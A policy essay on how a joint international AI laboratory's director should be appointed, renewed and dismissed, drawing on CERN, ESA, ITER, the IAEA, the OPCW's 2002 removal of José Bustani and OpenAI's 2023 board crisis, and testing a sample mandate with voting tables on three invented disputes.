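The worst drawback of a single term is that the council loses its easiest way to get rid of a mediocre director. Suppose three in ten directors turn out badly. If directors serve five-year terms, renewable once, and the council renews only the good ones, ten appointments would produce 15 years under bad directors and 70 under good ones. The laboratory would be badly led about 18% of the time, compared with 30% under single eight-year terms. This comparison overstates the benefit of renewal because it assumes that the council can tell good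 directors from bad ones and votes on nothing else. If the council sometimes refuses to renew a good director for being too honest, the benefit is smaller.

A single term can also end at the wrong moment. Heuer's two extra years at CERN kept him in charge while the laboratory repaired and upgraded the LHC. In the last year or so of a term, governments that dislike the departing director's decisions can wait for the next one, while senior staff start trying to impress possible successors.

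A director may also want another job afterwards, as Grossi's campaign illustrates. Suppose a government can raise the director's chance of a good post from 20% to 40%, and the director values that post at 60 points. The favour is worth 12 points, just below the 15 the director loses by giving in. If the post is worth 100 points, the favour is worth 20, and the director gives in even though no second term is possible. In AI, the next job might well be at a company that supplies the laboratory or competes with it. Paying departing directors a year's salary not to work for any supplier or competitor during that year would reduce the temptation at a modest cost.

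A single six-year term looks slightly better for an AI laboratory. The council has other ways to deal with a weak director, including outside assessments and dismissal, but it is much less likely to discover what a director hoping for renewal left out of a report. Six years is also short enough to limit the damage from a poor choice.

The council could keep the power to extend the term once, by up to a year, to finish a project or cover a failed search. If a full second term is worth 100 points to the director, one extra year is worth perhaps 20. Even a government whose vote had a 25% chance of deciding the extension could then offer only an expected 5 points, well short of the 15 it would need.

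Members who insist on a renewable term should appoint the director by a two-thirds majority of all members but renew the term by a simple majority of all members. On a seven-member council, this cuts the chance that one government's vote decides the renewal from 25% to 8% in the less favourable column of the table. It also means that four governments could keep a director the other three wanted to replace. The vote should be secret, and it should take place a year before the term ends so that a director who loses has time to hand over.

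## Removing the director

Dismissing a director before the term ends is much harder for some organisations' councils than for others. The table uses today's membership, and its last column covers a director whose own government votes against dismissal.

| | Rule | Votes to dismiss | Smallest group that can block | If the director's state votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Two-thirds of all 25 | 17 | 9 | 17 of the other 24 |
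| ESA | Two-thirds of all 23 | 16 | 8 | 16 of the other 22 |
| ITER | Unanimity for "replacement" | 7 | 1 | Impossible |
| IAEA | No rule; ordinary Board decisions take a majority of those voting | 18 if all 35 vote | 18 | 18 of the other 34 |

The ITER Agreement, as the European Commission published it, has no article that takes away a member's vote because the director is one of its nationals. It does address conflicts of interest in mediation, where someone from another member replaces the council's chair if the chair's own member is involved in the dispute. The agreement's word "replacement" might mean only choosing a successor, but dismissal would then fall under the council's general powers, which also require unanimity.

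Members hold the veto, though, and the EU countries share one seat through Euratom. Japan could have vetoed Osamu Motojima's removal. Italy can't protect Pietro Barabaschi, the current director, unless it persuades Euratom to vote against his removal.

An AI laboratory could bar the director's home state from voting on dismissal, but this lowers the number of votes needed only if the state is also excluded from the total. On a council of seven, two-thirds of all members is five. If the home state can't vote but still counts as a member, dismissal needs five of the other six votes, as if the home state had voted no. If the home state isn't counted, four of the six are enough.

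The CERN Convention has a similar problem with debtors. A member that owes too much loses its vote, but dismissing the director still takes two-thirds of "all the Member States". If that phrase is read literally, the debtor counts toward the total, so its lost vote makes dismissal harder.

The IAEA Statute has no procedure for removing the director. One can argue that a Board with the power to appoint and "control" the director can also dismiss the director, perhaps with the approval of the General Conference, which must approve the appointment. One can also argue that the director is entitled to serve the full four-year term. The Board has never tested either argument. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose treaty has the same gap, dismissed their director in 2002.

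### The case against José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones. In 2002 it had 145 member states. All of them belonged to its Conference, and 41 sat on its Executive Council. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had run it since 1997. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. The United States supported him. Bustani later recalled, in a letter to Secretary of State Colin Powell that the OPCW circulated, that an American representative had thanked him after the reappointment for his "tireless work".

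By late January 2002 the United States wanted Bustani out. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reported that the United States, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea first asked Brazil to arrange his departure quietly. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy, John Gee of Australia.

The State Department then circulated about thirty complaints, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). The department accused Bustani of mismanaging money, demoralising his staff and treating the Executive Council with contempt. It also claimed that he had threatened five states with punitive inspections after they complained to him, and that he had offered his inspectors for UN work in Iraq against members' wishes. The department said the OPCW was so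 short of money that year that it was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections.

Bustani blamed the shortage on the budget the United States had insisted on. Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian disarmament group, thought about a quarter of the complaints came from inadequate funding, for which Washington was largely responsible. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session of the Conference* (2002), Bustani told members that the auditors had found nothing wrong with the 2001 accounts. He had also offered to face an independent inquiry, and his critics had refused. If they had strong evidence of mismanagement, an inquiry would have been a good way to show it.

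Many people suspected that Iraq was the real reason. Bustani was trying to bring it into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while Washington was considering war. The State Department denied any connection. Trevor Findlay, who ran a research group on treaty verification in London, called one such account "one-sided and misleading". He thought, plausibly, that the American campaign was clumsy but that the OPCW's management also left "a lot to be desired".

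The most awkward evidence against Bustani is in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (Mahley, 2002). Donald Mahley, the American representative, quoted a document that he said Bustani had given only to the United States on 5 April. In it, Bustani offered to appoint an American, "freely chosen by the United States", as his deputy if this helped to avoid a special session on his dismissal. That same day, Bustani wrote to every member's foreign minister that he would not give large contributors special treatment. If Mahley quoted the document fairly, the threat of dismissal led even a defiant director to offer a government the kind of influence he was denouncing.

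### How the votes fell

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. By Bustani's figures, it owed €12 million for the year and had already paid half. He asked the delegates whether €6 million was too high a price for the organisation's independence.

In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five against, and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members. Washington then called a special session of the Conference. The delegates spent 24 hours looking for a consensus (OPCW, 2002) and voted on 22 April. OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002) lists 48 votes for dismissal, seven against and 43 abstentions.

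This time the motion passed, because the two bodies count votes differently. Stanič (2004) points out in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that the treaty requires two-thirds of the Council's members but only two-thirds of the Conference members present and voting. In the Conference, 37 of the 55 votes cast would have been enough. The Council's motion would also have passed under that rule, with 17 of 22 votes. Under the Council's rule, dismissal in the Conference would have needed 97 votes, 49 more than it received. The 43 governments that abstained, including France, made it easier to dismiss Bustani without having to say whether he deserved it.

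Bustani left immediately, and Gee, the deputy he had tried to remove, took over. In July the members appointed an Argentine, Rogelio Pfirter, by acclamation. They wanted to return to consensus after a divisive vote, according to the Acronym Institute. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, reports that in October they took steps to ease the organisation's financial problems. The members had controlled the budget all along, so these steps don't prove that Bustani had caused the problems.

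### Judgment 2232

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, and won in July 2003. The OPCW had argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the director wasn't a staff member and the decision to remove him was political. *Judgment No. 2232* rejected both points and held that ending one official's appointment early is an administrative decision, whatever the politics behind it.

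The tribunal accepted that the members had called the special session properly. But it found their reasons "extremely vague", because the decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence" in the director. The judges reasoned that a fixed term helps to protect the independence of an organisation's head, and that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if members could end it at their "unfettered discretion". The tribunal left open whether a director could be dismissed for grave misconduct, but only after making a defence before "an independent and impartial body", and Bustani had never had such a hearing.

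The judges set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, less anything it had already paid him for leaving. They also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and Pfirter had already held it for nearly a year.

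The principle was strong, but the remedy would hardly deter a government. Pfirter's basic net salary was at most $142,813 a year, according to OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002). At that rate, the rest of Bustani's term would have cost about $436,000 before allowances and deductions. The members share such bills, so the United States would have paid under $100,000.

Critics can reasonably object that a director is not an ordinary employee. *Casenote*, an academic commentary on the judgment, notes that the head of an international organisation has a dual position, and that employment is only one part of it. A director who has lost the members' trust may be unable to get a budget approved, even after winning in court. The judgment doesn't solve that problem, but it does require members who say they have lost trust to explain why.

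### What the judgment means for the IAEA

Before the vote, the OPCW's legal adviser argued in OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) that members could not dismiss a director during the term at all, because the treaty fixed its length and gave them no power to end it. This went further than the tribunal later did. The adviser worked for Bustani, who circulated the opinion, so it was hardly impartial.

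IAEA staff take employment disputes to the same ILO tribunal, so the judgment is a better guide to what the Board could do. The Board would probably need evidence of grave misconduct and would have to give the director a fair hearing. Its "control" over the director gives it a stronger argument than the OPCW had, but control over someone's work doesn't obviously include the freedom to end their term. A CERN director dismissed without reasons could also cite the judgment, although CERN's Convention, unlike the OPCW's treaty, expressly allows dismissal.

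The easiest solution is to settle these questions in the director's contract. In 1999 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, realised that its texts didn't cover disputes with its director, so it named the ILO tribunal in the contract to hear them. The OPCW missed a similar chance in July 2002, when Pfirter's terms let him resign with six months' notice but didn't cover dismissal.

### Quieter ways to remove a director

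Member states rarely dismiss a director openly. Klabbers, in *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004), notes that clashes between members and directors usually die down or end with the director not being reappointed or a member leaving. Refusing reappointment is the simplest option for governments because they only have to wait for the term to end and need no evidence of misconduct.

If member states can't wait for the director's term to end, they can negotiate an early exit. Bustani said that if he had resigned, his opponents would have given him a "dignified" departure and even praised his work. When ITER replaced Motojima a few months early, it called the change an "early handover", thanked him and announced that he would be Emeritus Director-General. A deal like this spares the staff months of uncertainty and avoids a vote that one member could veto. But outsiders can't tell whether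 the director left for being incompetent or for being too honest. An AI laboratory should publish any exit agreement, including payments and promises of another job.

Members can also put pressure on a director more crudely, by withholding money. A CERN member loses its vote only when its debt exceeds its contributions for the current and previous years combined, so a government could withhold nearly two years' contributions and still vote on the director's dismissal. At an AI laboratory, a member that withholds money or computing time for more than 60 days should lose its vote on the director, and the majority should be calculated without that member. Members should still be free to leave, as the United States left UNESCO over how its director, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, ran it.

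The CERN and ESA councils can also leave the post empty and appoint an acting head with less authority. Neither CERN's Convention nor ESA's, which JAXA's *Article XII* reproduces, requires a special majority for this, so an ordinary vote is apparently enough. Dismissing CERN's director takes 17 votes, but once the director's term has ended, seven votes could install an acting head at a poorly attended meeting.

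Sometimes a single powerful government keeps the director's post empty. The United States held up Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala's appointment as head of the World Trade Organization until after its presidential election in November 2020, according to the Third World Network. An AI laboratory's mandate should limit any acting appointment to six months and give the acting head the same emergency powers and duty to report as the director.

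### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make the decision last. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 its non-profit board still controlled the company that built its models. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They didn't need the investors' consent, and Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

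Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a new board, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

The staff knew how to build the next model and could take that knowledge elsewhere. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft had committed around $13 billion, supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so it could have carried on the work with the same people. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept control of the company but lost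 almost all its staff.

The board made its position worse by explaining little. In 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said that the board had first learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Staff might still have sided with him if they had heard this when the board dismissed him, but they would have known what the dispute was about. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supported those conclusions.

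Bustani's opponents had been just as vague about their reasons, but they succeeded in removing him. Both outcomes suited whoever controlled the money. His organization's largest funder wanted him out, while OpenAI's largest investor was willing to employ Altman and his whole team.

A treaty organisation would be in less danger from investors. Its main funders would normally sit on the council, so they could argue about the dismissal before it happened. EFAI is an exception because companies are to supply most of its declared funding. If a company could stop paying when the director changed, it would have some of Microsoft's power. The laboratory's funding contracts should rule that out, and no partner should hold a licence that lets it continue the laboratory's work on its own.

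A more serious risk is that the staff might leave. Companies would gladly hire a joint AI laboratory's best researchers, whereas no rival employer was waiting to hire hundreds of chemical weapons inspectors in 2002. The researchers would have no shares to protect, so they might care less about who runs the laboratory, but they would also have less to lose by leaving. The laboratory would at least keep the model weights. The council should have a deputy ready to take over before it votes, and it should give the staff its reasons on the day of the vote.

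### When the council should be able to dismiss

Mahley (2002) makes the best case for letting member states dismiss the director at will. In *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, he compared the members to a company's shareholders and the Executive Council to its board, and said that a director "serves at their pleasure". A company doesn't have to prove misconduct to change its chief executive, and an AI laboratory should not spend years under someone its members no longer trust.

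This rule leaves an honest director open to removal for reporting that a popular model is dangerous, and it protects a poor director who has loyal friends. If removal takes five votes on a council of seven, a director who keeps three governments happy with contracts or early access is safe, however bad the laboratory's results.

The members could be allowed to dismiss the director only for stated causes. Scott suggested three in the Bustani case: corruption, ignoring the members' directions and exceeding the director's legal powers. Such a list gives an honest director much more security, but it wrongly protects one who is also ineffective. The 2013 assessment of ITER called the project's leadership weak, but Scott's list would not have allowed the members to dismiss its director, Motojima, for that.

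A list of stated causes can also put a good director at risk of removal. For example, a director who refuses the council's order to delete an embarrassing test result is ignoring a direction, but is also doing what a good director should do. The list should therefore exclude reports and emergency stops made in good faith. It should also include repeated failure to meet targets that the council and director agreed in advance, so that the council can remove an ineffective director.

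**Dismissal after an independent finding.** Under this procedure, a panel from outside the laboratory hears both sides and decides whether the accusation is true before the council votes. ITER's management assessor has some of the necessary powers, including full access to staff and records, but the council decides what the assessor examines. A dismissal panel should be free to examine whatever is relevant, including the council's own conduct.

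This rule wrongly protects a director whose misconduct is hard to prove. A director who regularly withholds relevant facts from the council may never write down anything false. An inquiry also takes time, during which a reckless director could do real damage. The council could suspend the director in the meantime, but then the rule leaves an innocent director vulnerable. A few governments could make a weak accusation a week before an unwelcome report was due and have the director suspended by the due date. If those governments also chose the panel, the hearing might not help the director much.

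An AI laboratory should allow its director to be dismissed only for stated causes, and only after an independent panel has found against the director. The members could agree on a pool of ten panellists when they appoint the director, before any accusation has been made, and draw three by lot when a case arises. The panel would have 45 days to reach its finding. Dismissal would also require the votes of two-thirds of all members, so the council could still keep a director who had made a forgivable mistake.

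Suspension should need the same majority as removal and end automatically after 45 days. The deputy would take over with the director's full powers, and any report already due would go to the members on time. That would remove much of the reason to suspend a director just to delay bad news.

The director also needs a quick way to challenge the result. The judgment in Bustani's case came almost 15 months after his dismissal, too late to be much use to the organisation. The contract should name a tribunal that will rule within 90 days and can reinstate the director, and the council should appoint only an acting head until the tribunal rules.

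## A sample mandate, tested on three disputes

The invented laboratory in this example has twelve member states, called A to M (there is no I), which contribute 40, 15, 10, 8, 7, 5, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 per cent of its money and computing time. Member A contributes as much as the next four together. The laboratory competes with private companies, so its director gets fairly wide authority over research.

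How easily the council can act depends on how it counts votes:

| Rule | Needed to pass | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | 8 of 12 | 5 |
| Unanimity | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| Simple majority of all members | 7 of 12 | 6 |
| Two-thirds by contribution | Members paying 66.7% | A alone |

Under the last rule, nothing can pass without A, because the other eleven members pay only 60%. Without A, it takes at least four members to block anything, because B, C and D together pay 33%, just short of the required third.

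Giving each member one vote has the opposite problem. The eight smallest contributors pay 27% of the budget, and under the two-thirds rule they could outvote the four governments that pay the other 73%.

### The mandate

Under the sample mandate, votes are counted by member state and not weighted by financial contribution. If one government could block every decision, the director would soon treat it as the boss. Each unit in the table is 1% of the year's computing time.

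| Decision | Who decides | Votes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and permanent bans on research | Council | 8 of 12 | CERN protects its programmes from narrow majorities this way |
| Annual budget | Council | Two-thirds of those voting | Absent members can't block CERN's budget |
| Research projects | Director, but council for a training run above 20 units | None, or 7 of 12 for a large run | CERN's Research Board picks experiments without government delegates |
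| Moving computing time between programmes | Director up to 10 units, council above that | None, or 8 of 12 above 10 units | ITER's director had too little control over what members supplied |
| Most staff | Director | None | National claims on posts weakened ITER |
| Deputy and head of safety | Council, on the director's proposal | 8 of 12 to appoint or dismiss | CERN and ESA fill senior posts this way |
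| Release of research results | Director | None | CERN has to make its results available |
| Giving model weights to anyone outside | Council | 8 of 12 each time | ESA's rule on sharing data would be unsafe here |
| Safety reports to members | Director and head of safety, separately | None | The IAEA's director must pass on inspectors' findings |
| Public summary of a safety report | Director, after 30 days | 8 of 12 can delay it | Grossi couldn't publish his evidence while Iran was rebutting it |
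| Emergency stop | Director or staff on duty | None | ITER's director is personally responsible for safety |
| Restart after a stop | Director, if the head of safety and an outside evaluator agree | 8 of 12 can refuse | ITER can't assemble its reactor without an outside regulator |
| Annual assessment | Independent assessor | None | An outside assessment pushed ITER's council into reform |
| Other directives | Council | 7 of 12 | Seven of CERN's 25 members could pass an order at a thin meeting |
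| Appointment for a single six-year term | Council | 8 of 12 | Washington tried to deny ElBaradei another term |
| Dismissal for a stated cause | Independent panel, then council | 8 of 12 | Bustani lost his job without a hearing |
| Changes to the founding text | Every member | 12 of 12 | CERN's treaty works this way |

Asking the council to approve two senior posts shouldn't slow the laboratory much. ESA's member states appointed a new finance director at a two-day meeting in June 2026 that also dealt with a Greek satellite programme, according to Space and Defense's *Key outcomes of the 347th ESA Council meeting* (2026).

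A vote before dismissal also protects the head of safety better than a lawsuit afterwards. The head of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ended the contracts of two deputies soon after she took office in March 2021. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported that the International Labour Organization's tribunal had ordered the WTO to compensate them. A head of safety who won a similar case nearly five years after dismissal would already have lost any influence over the model.

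The row on model weights deliberately departs from ESA's practice. ESA's Convention, as published in the United Nations Treaty Series, requires the agency to disclose the inventions and technical data it owns to its member states, which can use them free of charge. That is fair for a satellite component that every member has paid for, but weights are arguably technical data, so copying the clause might oblige the director to send the model to twelve governments.

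### Member A wants more computing time

The laboratory divides its 100 units as in the earlier seven-member example, so the core programme has 30 left at the end of June. Member A then demands 15 of them for a chip-design model that its industry ministry wants.

The director has to refuse, because an instruction from one government doesn't count and the move is above the 10-unit limit. Member A takes the demand to the council, where B, C and J support it. These four members pay 67% of the budget.

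| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails, with 4 votes of the 8 needed |
| Unanimity | Fails |
| Simple majority of all members | Fails, with 4 votes of the 7 needed |
| Two-thirds by contribution | Passes, although eight members voted against |

The sample mandate stops A here, but A can try again with different allies. It needs seven, and could recruit the seven smallest members. If A promised each of them one of the 15 units, it would win with exactly eight votes and keep eight units for itself. Counting members prevents A from using its share of the budget to control the laboratory, but A can still win votes with favours.

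Member A would need even fewer votes, only seven, if it presented its demand as a directive. The founding text should therefore forbid the council from using a directive for anything that has its own row in the table. Someone will still argue about which row applies. The IAEA Statute lets a simple majority of the Board add to the list of questions that need two-thirds. An AI laboratory could copy that rule, but require eight votes to take a question off the list.

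A nervous director could also, without a vote, offer A ten units under the transfer power and add the rest from the reserve. So neither power should extend to work that a single member has asked for.

CERN and ITER give more protection to the members who would lose from a change. When a decision at CERN needs two-thirds of all members and concerns a particular programme, the majority must also include two-thirds of the states taking part in that programme. If A tried to take its 15 units from a project that only D, E and G had joined, two of those three would have to agree. Under the ITER Agreement, in the text the European Commission published, the council can change which member supplies which components only with the consent of the members concerned, so any one of them can block the change. CERN's rule would suit an AI laboratory better, because under ITER's a single government could keep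 an obsolete project going.

The mandate works least well after A has lost the vote. Half the year's computing time, or 50 units, remains, and 20 of those units are on machines that A supplies. If A withholds them by claiming that its computing centres are busy, the laboratory has 30 units left for the second half of the year.

The nearest precedent is the IAEA Statute's rules on nuclear material. A member that makes material available to the agency can't insist on a separate store for it or "designate the specific project" that will use it. The member must also deliver the material without delay when the agency asks. A joint AI laboratory should copy both rules, though they have had little testing because the IAEA never became the large fuel supplier its founders imagined. The Statute also lets a member keep its enriched uranium or plutonium in its own stores until the agency calls for it.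 The laboratory has the same weakness with A's machines.

Cash penalties help only if A pays them. Depending less on A is a better protection, and CERN's Convention allows for this by letting its council cap the percentage of a programme's costs that any one member pays. If the invented laboratory capped A at 25%, the other eleven would cover 75% of the costs instead of 60%, so each would pay a quarter more. B's share would rise from 15% to 18.75%. Some of them would probably decide to accept A's influence instead. A cheaper alternative is to let A keep paying 40% but require most of it in cash, which the laboratory would spend on machines it controls.

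These protections have to be in the founding text, because A could veto them later. Under the IAEA's looser amendment rule, a change binds every member once the General Conference approves it by a two-thirds vote and two-thirds of all members accept it. A member that can't accept the change may leave. That rule would let the laboratory repair its mandate without A's consent, but it would also let eight members remove the director's duty to report.

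### Five members want a finding kept back

During a test, the laboratory's newest model finds a way into the software that runs hospital equipment in most member states. The director wants to report it. A, B, C, D and F, which have the largest security services and together pay 78% of the budget, want to withhold the finding. The other seven want it reported.

The outcome depends on both the voting rule and which side has to win the vote. In the middle column, the director needs the council's permission to report, while in the last column the report goes out unless the council stops it.

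| Rule | Director needs permission | Council has to stop the report |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | Kept back, with 7 votes of 8 | Goes out, with 5 votes of 8 against it |
| Unanimity | Kept back | Goes out |
| Simple majority of all members | Goes out, with 7 votes of 7 | Goes out, with 5 votes of 7 against it |
| Two-thirds by contribution | Kept back, with 22% in favour | Kept back, with 78% against it |

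If the five objectors were the smallest contributors, they would pay only 10% between them, and the last row would show the report being published in both columns. Weighted voting would let rich members, but not poor ones, suppress a finding about their own interests.

Under the sample mandate, there is no vote on the report to members. The director and the head of safety each send it to all twelve governments. The five could try to delay the public summary, but they would need three more votes.

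They might try secrecy law next. The IAEA Statute has good wording for this, because it forbids staff to disclose confidential information but makes that duty "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so a duty to report comes first. The security exception in CERN's Convention looks more threatening, since it lets a member withhold information if it thinks that sharing it would harm its security. But the exception covers only information in the member's own possession, and here the laboratory made the discovery itself. That limit would be harder to apply if A's security service had tipped off the testers.

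With two more votes, the five could also pass a directive telling the director to repeat the experiment three times before reporting. This might delay the report until spring, even though the request sounds responsible. To prevent this, the mandate needs a reporting deadline, such as 72 hours from the first credible result, and the report should mark which parts are uncertain.

The budget gives the five much more leverage. It needs two-thirds of those voting, and seven votes against five is only 58%. The five could reject next year's budget until the director became more cooperative, without ever mentioning the report. The mandate doesn't currently prevent this. It should say that last year's budget continues, month by month, until the council adopts a new one. The director would then lose any planned increase but could still pay the staff. Even so, no mandate can fully protect the laboratory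 if five governments that pay 78% of its costs are prepared to stop paying.

The mandate also omits any duty to tell the software's maker about the flaw, although twelve governments learn of it and only the maker can fix it. The director should have to warn the maker within the same 72 hours, before anything becomes public.

Two smaller rules, borrowed from CERN and ESA, would help. CERN's *Council rules of procedure* let the chair of the audit committee attend all council sessions, including closed ones. If the head of safety had the same right, the five could not discuss the finding without someone present who had seen the test. The ESA Convention, in the text on JAXA's website, requires the agency to publish its director's annual report to the council. The AI laboratory's annual report should list every safety finding whose publication the council has delayed, even if only by date and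 subject. Otherwise, eight members could renew a delay indefinitely without anyone outside knowing.

### The director defies the council

The director has started a project to build a video generator and plans to spend 12 units on it, one a week. The council thinks the project falls outside the laboratory's mission. Nine members vote for a directive to stop. The director says the work will pay for itself and carries on.

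The directive is lawful, and no safety report or emergency stop is involved, so the director has no protected reason for refusing. An independent panel hears both sides and finds that the director ignored a valid instruction. The council then votes on dismissal. One member has changed its mind since the directive, so eight vote in favour and four, including the director's home state, vote against.

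| Rule | Home state is G, which pays 5% | Home state is A, which pays 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | Dismissed, 8 of 12 | Dismissed, 8 of 12 |
| Unanimity | Stays | Stays |
| Simple majority of all members | Dismissed, 8 of 12 | Dismissed, 8 of 12 |
| Two-thirds by contribution | Dismissed, with 90% | Stays, with 55% |

In both columns, K, L and M vote with the home state. Under the sample mandate the director is removed, but would have stayed if one of the eight had voted the other way.

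Barring the home state from the vote would make no difference on this council. Two-thirds of the remaining eleven is 7.3, so dismissal would still need eight votes, just as it does when the home state votes no. Under weighted voting, it would make a large difference. If A couldn't vote and its share didn't count, the others would hold 60 points and dismissal would need 40, which is exactly what B, C, D and E hold together. Those four governments could then remove a director who had the support of the other eight, including A.

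The mandate's first weakness here is delay. The panel has up to 45 days, and during that time the project uses more than six of its 12 units, so a director who is eventually removed could still finish half the video generator. The council could suspend the director, but that also takes eight votes and is harsh before anyone has heard the director's case. It would be better to enforce the directive without waiting for a decision on the director's removal. If the director hasn't carried out a directive within five working days, the deputy should have to do it, while the director stays in office and argues the case before the panel. This power must not extend to safety reports or emergency stops, or the council could use the deputy to cancel them.

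The second weakness is that five votes block a dismissal, and a director could easily win over the five smallest members, which pay only a tenth of the budget. One remedy is a second route to dismissal, open to any seven members who together pay more than half the budget. The seven largest pay 90%, so the small members could no longer protect a bad director alone. Member A still couldn't block the second route alone, since the other eleven pay 60%. The director would lose some security, because seven votes are easier to get than eight, but the panel would still have to find a stated cause first.

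After the vote, the director should be able to go straight to a tribunal. At the chemical weapons organisation, staff normally had to take a dispute to an internal appeals body first. The Administrative Tribunal heard Bustani's case without this step, which it found unworkable because he would have been appealing to a body set up under his own authority and waiting for his successor to make the final decision. Another tribunal might be stricter, so the director's contract should say that no internal appeal is necessary.

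### If the members want closer control

To give the members more control of the laboratory, a drafter would probably start by having the council approve each project and letting seven members dismiss the director without a stated cause. The director would still need to receive a hearing and written reasons. Even then, a tribunal that followed the Bustani judgment might object.

These changes settle the third dispute quickly. The council cancels the video project, and a director who continues it loses the job by eight votes to four, one more vote than required.

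Applying the lower threshold to computing time as well would make the first dispute worse, because Member A would need six allies instead of seven to get its 15 units. A drafter who wants closer control by all the members should therefore keep the eight-vote rule for any transfer that mainly benefits one of them.

In the second dispute, this drafter might require the council's permission before anything becomes public. The threshold should be seven votes, because the five objectors could block publication if it were eight. Even at seven, they could keep the summary secret by winning over one more government, which would split the council six to six. The director will also know that the objectors are only two votes short of the number needed for dismissal.

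The duty to report to all the members should stay unchanged. Councils that want close control need that duty most, because they can't control a danger they haven't been told about.

### If one state is to lead

Member A's 40% is too small for this design. If votes are proportional to contributions and a simple majority decides, the other eleven members could outvote it by 60 to 40. The drafter would have to give A more votes than it pays for, or persuade it to pay more. Forethought would give the United States 52%, which is enough. It intends the other countries to have "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions", according to an introduction to the series.

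A has 52% of the votes, so it wins the first dispute immediately. The director moves the 15 units, and the core programme loses half of what it had left. Members who accept a lead state have more or less agreed to this, but they could reserve a minimum for safety research that A can't reduce.

In the second dispute, A could withhold the safety report alone, because doing so isn't on Forethought's list of major decisions. If the drafter adds it to the list, the outcome depends on which version of the voting rule is used. Suppose all twelve members are founders and the eleven others share the remaining 48% of the votes in proportion to what they pay. A, B, C, D and F then have 82%. That is enough to withhold the report under Forethought's draft treaty, but not under its summary, which would also require the support of eight of the twelve founders.

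In the third dispute, A decides whether the director stays. If the director comes from A, the other members can do very little. They might accept that in return for choosing the head of safety without A's vote.

Forethought also suggests a technical safeguard, if it proves feasible. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. In the invented laboratory that means eight, so A couldn't take the model and use it alone. But any five members could refuse to unlock it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, and the director would have no working model until they changed their minds.

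Forethought gives a seat on the board only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so M, with exactly 1%, would not get one. Intelsat's permanent agreement, which JAXA reproduces, let several small investors group together and share one governor. J, K, L and M could do the same and cast their votes together. But a group could lose its governor if one member left and the rest no longer qualified. A could therefore try to break up a troublesome group by tempting one member away.

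A drafter who wants A to have the most influence, but not control, could cap A's vote at 30% and divide the remaining 70% among the other eleven states in proportion to what they pay. Those eleven could then reach two-thirds without A. A would need at least one ally to block a decision, and the vote of H, which pays 3%, would be just enough.
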